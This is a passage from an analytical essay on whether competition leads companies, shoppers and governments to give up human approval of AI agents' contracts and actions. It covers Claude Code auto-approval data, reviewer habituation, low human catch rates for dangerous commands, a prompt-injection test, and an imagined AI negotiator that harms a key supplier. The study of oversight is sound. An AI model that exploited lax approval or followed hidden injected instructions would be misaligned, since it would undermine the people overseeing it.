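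The record also contains little evidence about races between several partners, where waiting should be most dangerous. Britain couldn't end its war with the United States by signing with someone else, and only the Soviet Union could agree to limit Soviet missiles. France, however, could have kept Louisiana or looked for another buyer, and this is the case in which fear of losing the offer visibly changed what the slower government did. That fits the argument that outside options create most of the pressure, but five treaties chosen because they are famous aren't enough to measure how strong it is.

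### When terms take minutes

The old waiting periods were long, but the balance of power usually changed much more slowly. Suppose the stronger of two powers doubles its strength every year while the other's stays the same. If the stronger power starts with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that chance depends on the two powers' relative strength, each wait would change the odds as follows.

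| Length of wait | Growth of the stronger power | Its chance of winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two days (the Senate's vote on Ghent) | 0.4% | 60.1% |
| Four months (the limit set at Ghent) | 26% | 65% |
| Six months (the limit for Louisiana) | 41% | 68% |

The Treaty of Ghent, signed in December 1814, allowed four months for the exchange of ratifications. That deadline was reasonable then, but today it would give the stronger power a good reason to ask for new terms. The two days the Senate took to approve the treaty would hardly matter.

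Governments should not assume that they can approve every agreement in two days. The Treaty of Ghent was short and mostly restored prewar borders, so senators could see what it meant, and the country badly wanted peace. Senators might need months to understand the formula for a value merger, even if a computer delivered it in a second. Governments can still save the time that treaties once spent on ships or waiting for a legislature to meet.

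Instant messages also make a standstill easier to arrange. Two powers that reached terms could order every ship to hold its position, and the order would reach the captains within minutes. Addressing Britain's fear that the Americans would reopen the text would have required a separate measure, such as the yes-or-no vote that Congress later adopted for trade agreements.

Provisional application becomes riskier as the parties become faster. During the 60-day notice period for withdrawing from GATT, members could exchange only a modest amount of cheap steel. Two AIs sharing computing power and research could transfer most of what was valuable overnight, before a minister could give notice, and withdrawing afterward would not recover it.

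## Whether principals are giving up approval

A company can let its AI sign contracts for reasons unrelated to competition. If human review costs $200 per contract and saves $150 on average, the company should stop the reviews even if it has no competitors. Competition is the reason only if the company would rather keep the reviews but drops them because other companies sign faster or might start to.

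One way to tell the difference is whether the company would want approval back if all its rivals agreed to wait too. The carmakers in the earlier game would, because each made more when both kept their committees. The company with the expensive reviewers would refuse, because it would lose $50 on every contract. Companies rarely reveal which they would choose, so the evidence has to come from what they let their AIs do and the reasons they give.

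### Supplier contracts

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale to reach binding contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*. The article gives no results and doesn't state the limits on what the AIs may agree to. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (2026) describes a more modest role for the AI at Pactum, the company behind Walmart's chatbot. There, the agent assists with negotiation but doesn't lead it, and contract work is not yet fully autonomous on both sides.

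These accounts are compatible if the AI can only choose among terms that a person has already accepted. Walmart's chatbot worked this way in 2022. Maersk and Vodafone may have given their AIs more freedom, but a binding contract is not evidence that they did.

PYMNTS attributes the use of AI to the volume of negotiations, which no human team could handle. For many of Walmart's small suppliers, the alternative to a chatbot was probably no negotiation at all. Competition had little to do with it, because Walmart was renegotiating contracts with existing suppliers, and another retailer couldn't have taken its early-payment discount while a manager read the terms.

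If buyers raised the amount their AIs can spend without approval mainly during shortages, competition would be a more likely explanation. For example, a carmaker might raise its AI's limit from $50,000 to $5 million after losing three batches of batteries to a faster rival. If it raised the limit just as quickly for office furniture, which isn't scarce, lower costs or greater trust in the AI would explain the change better.

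Approving each contract wouldn't prevent every purchasing mistake. PYMNTS summarises a World Economic Forum article in which Rohan Sharma imagines an AI that negotiates small savings on so many contracts that it ruins a supplier the company depends on. Each contract could look good to the person approving it, so someone would have to add up the contracts' effects on that supplier to notice the harm.

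### What businesses and shoppers say they would allow

In early 2026 the payments company Visa and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 512 American business decision-makers about AI agents, and 53 per cent said they would let an agent negotiate prices or terms directly with other AI agents (Visa, 2026). Visa has a commercial interest in the result because it hopes to process the payments, and it didn't weight the answers to match American businesses as a whole.

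The survey question was about negotiating, so a purchasing director who reads every contract before signing it could have answered yes. The survey therefore can't show how many businesses would give an AI full authority to conclude agreements, or even authority within set limits.

Visa's survey of 2,000 American adults asked more directly about approval. Sixty per cent would not let an AI spend any amount without their approval, and only 27 per cent were comfortable with an AI spending on its own without limits. Shoppers rarely lose much to a faster rival, so these answers give a rough idea of what people want when competition is weak. If businesses gave up approval much faster than shoppers, competition might be part of the reason, but businesses also have far more purchases to approve. Visa could learn more by asking the same businesses whether they would let an AI sign if none of their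 competitors did.

### Mandates for an absent buyer

Someone who sends an agent shopping overnight can't approve the purchase, so the shop needs another way to know that the agent may buy. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains how European law could provide one. The European Union's digital identity wallet can hold an electronic statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for its user, with an end date and a list of permitted actions. The shop can check this statement online before the sale.

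If the agent goes over the limit, the shopper is generally not bound unless the shop had good reason to think the agent had permission, so shops have a reason to check the limit. A government whose envoy exceeds a secret limit has no such protection under the Vienna Convention. But the shopper has to reveal the limit to get this protection. A shop that would have sold a coat for €70 now knows that the agent can pay €100, and Liu's experiments showed how expensive that kind of leak can be.

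Rida distinguishes four degrees of delegation. In the first, the agent fills a basket and the user confirms the purchase. In the second, the agent handles routine jobs such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. The third uses the verifiable mandate. In the fourth, the agent carries out a chain of actions, from comparing prices to forwarding the invoice. Rida wants tighter controls as the agent's freedom grows, including a switch to stop it. The rules for using the wallet were still unfinished when Rida described it in December 2025.

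A spending limit also leaves many choices to the agent. PYMNTS gives the example of someone who asks for a holiday costing less than $3,000. The agent can book a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. There is often no record of which choices the customer made.

The Legal Context Protocol is a standard for keeping such records. The American Arbitration Association, which helps companies settle disputes, launched it in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. PYMNTS described a stronger control in September 2026, reporting that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off.

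Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms and computes their fingerprint, a code that would change if anybody altered the text. If it matches the fingerprint the seller quoted, the agent can pay, and the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, so in a later dispute either can recompute the fingerprint to prove which terms applied.

The idea that Legal Context Protocol halts purchases may come from *Level 3*, an optional part for sellers that want a signature. It recommends human review when an agent accepts a commitment above a threshold the buyer sets. A cautious company could choose $500 and a hurried one $5 million, so the protocol works equally well for companies that keep human approval and those that mostly give it up. It could also make giving up approval more attractive, since a reliable record makes a bad deal easier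 to dispute.

The law doesn't stop principals from giving up approval either. The Association points out that American law already provides for contracts between electronic agents, even if no person has reviewed the terms. Anthropic's staff were more pessimistic about the law after *Project Deal*, but the two views are compatible, because a law can make such a contract binding and still leave courts to decide who pays when the agent makes a strange mistake.

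Convenience is enough to explain why people let agents make deals without their approval, since they use agents to free themselves to do something else. A race could develop over scarce goods such as concert tickets. If agents with permission to buy took every seat within a second, a fan who wanted to approve the price first would never get a ticket. Fans would then give their agents more authority to buy tickets than groceries, and many would probably support a rule that made every agent wait.

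### When an agent should return to its user

The Financial Times published *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* on 18 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* recounts that, according to two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while reaching a fair outcome. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should seek guidance from its user, and how it can judge whether another AI is reliable without becoming increasingly suspicious. One possibility is to give each agent a digitally signed document containing its instructions and the rules it must follow. Clubic reports that Anthropic declined to comment.

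Anthropic evidently hasn't decided that its agents should act without approval. But its decision will affect many people at once, because most users keep a product's default settings. Competition could influence that decision even if no users are in a hurry.

Suppose one developer's agent asks for approval before every purchase over $50, and another's asks only above $500. Users who dislike interruptions switch to the second, so the first developer raises its limit to $500. Approval becomes rarer because the developers are competing for these users, even though no buyer lost a deal by waiting. Clubic reports that Anthropic has made autonomous agents its strategic priority as it prepares to go public, and that OpenAI and Meta also charge for personal agents. If developers repeatedly loosened their approval defaults soon after a rival did, that would suggest this kind of competition was happening.

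If default settings lead principals to give up approval, a treaty or trade agreement that made rival buyers wait for human approval would be aimed at the wrong people, and a rule about default settings would help more.

### Automatic approval in programming

The best data on how people use approval come from programmers, whose AI agents ask permission to run commands and change files. Approving a command is a much smaller decision than approving a contract, but programmers make this choice many times a day and their tools record it.

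Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the experienced users as having had roughly 750 sessions. They also interrupted the AI more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a sign that they were still watching, but The Decoder was less impressed by the increase.

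Some of the change may reflect which users stayed. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and appeared the following February, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the AI from the start.

People still supervise most of what agents do. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Claude estimated these figures, but they suggest that few of the actions were comparable to signing a treaty.

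*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 programmers and a survey of another 115. The programmers said that how closely they supervised an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the consequences of an action and time pressure. Of these, time pressure is the most likely to come from competition, although a programmer's deadline may have more to do with internal scheduling than with a rival company.

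Available products also limit the choice. In five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), users mostly had to choose between constant permission requests and letting another AI judge what was safe. Users who let the AI judge may have wanted a bounded mandate that the product didn't offer.

A mandate might not have protected the principals well, though. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote beforehand stopped fewer unauthorised actions than either human approval of each action or automatic review by an AI. People apparently are not very good at predicting what they will need to forbid.

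Approval can also weaken even when everyone keeps the formal step. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects in 2025, and compared the first and last tenths of each person's reviews.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
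| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became more approving out of habit, partly because those who did also tended to write fewer comments, but they can't rule out that the code improved. If habit is the explanation, projects were waiting longer for less careful reviews, since the typical wait rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second.

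In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says a separate AI check tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the requests turned off.

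To compare people with the automatic check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell as they went through more requests, to about 5 per cent after 50 or more.

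Those catch rates are very low. In the earlier contract example, reviewers who caught 13.6 per cent of bad deals would be worth having only if the lapse risk were below about 1 per cent. Reviewers who caught 5 per cent would do more harm than good even if no offer ever lapsed. Human approval also added almost nothing to the automatic check. The software alone stopped 937 dangerous commands, and requiring human approval as well would have raised the total to 943.

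This result calls for caution because Anthropic both sells the product and ran the test, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and we can't tell how many harmless commands the software would have blocked.

Anthropic's other figures are more encouraging for ratification. Its users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A plan is more like a finished contract than an individual request is, because the user sees the whole job and decides once. Many of the users who rejected plans may have wanted a different plan rather than spotted a mistake, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But a rejection rate that high shows that users aren't approving plans out of habit.

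Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were safety, output and the approval fatigue it had already described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Among its business customers, those using automatic approval produced about 25 per cent more finished pieces of code. The most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted it first, so automatic approval may not explain the whole difference. If it does, the gain is large enough to put pressure on competitors that still approve every command, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

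Developers already compete over automatic approval, at least on safety. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could trick AI agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automatic approval on, compared with 5.83 per cent against OpenAI's equivalent, though OpenAI has since released a new version. This competition might produce better safety checks as well as fewer requests for human approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

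A race among the companies that use these tools could be visible in what they do after an accident. A company might restore manual approval after its agent deletes a customer database, find that rivals are releasing products faster, and turn approval off again six months later. If its engineers still thought approval was needed, fatigue alone wouldn't explain the reversal.

### Nuclear weapons and treaties

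No government is publicly known to have let an AI conclude an international agreement. In November 2024 the presidents of two rival powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Their statement is about launching missiles, not about who may sign a treaty, but it is relevant because both leaders were willing to rule out the fastest option even though a government under nuclear attack might have only minutes to respond. They may not have given up much, since a country whose submarines would survive a first strike can take longer to respond. Similarly, a carmaker with spare batteries can wait for its committee to approve a deal.

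The statement is also weak protection. It is a political declaration rather than a treaty, so now that Biden has left office, his successors can abandon it without breaking any legal obligation. It also provides no way to check what either side's computers can do. A visible sign of a race would be one government automating part of its launch decision and citing the other's systems as the reason. For treaties, the equivalent would be a government signing through its AI because a partner had threatened to go to a faster rival that night.

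### Developers' promises to pause

The clearest case of competition weakening a promise to wait comes from AI developers. Anthropic had promised to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced this policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

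Anthropic's condition about competitors is hard to explain by convenience or trust. A company that had decided pauses were useless would have dropped them whether it was ahead or behind. Anthropic kept the pause for when it could pause without falling behind.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves. The heads of two rival developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, supported it. The two carmakers would likewise agree if somebody proposed that both keep their committees.

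The companies' statements are weaker evidence than a pause would be. A company that expects no agreement can safely support one, and the only step that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take was to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Their support would be more convincing if they named a date, stopped together and let each other check. A pause in development also costs far more than a month spent reading a contract, so a company that couldn't afford the pause might easily afford the month. A few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. If the others paused, they would still have to compete with Meta, just as two carmakers would still have to compete with a third that their agreement didn't cover.
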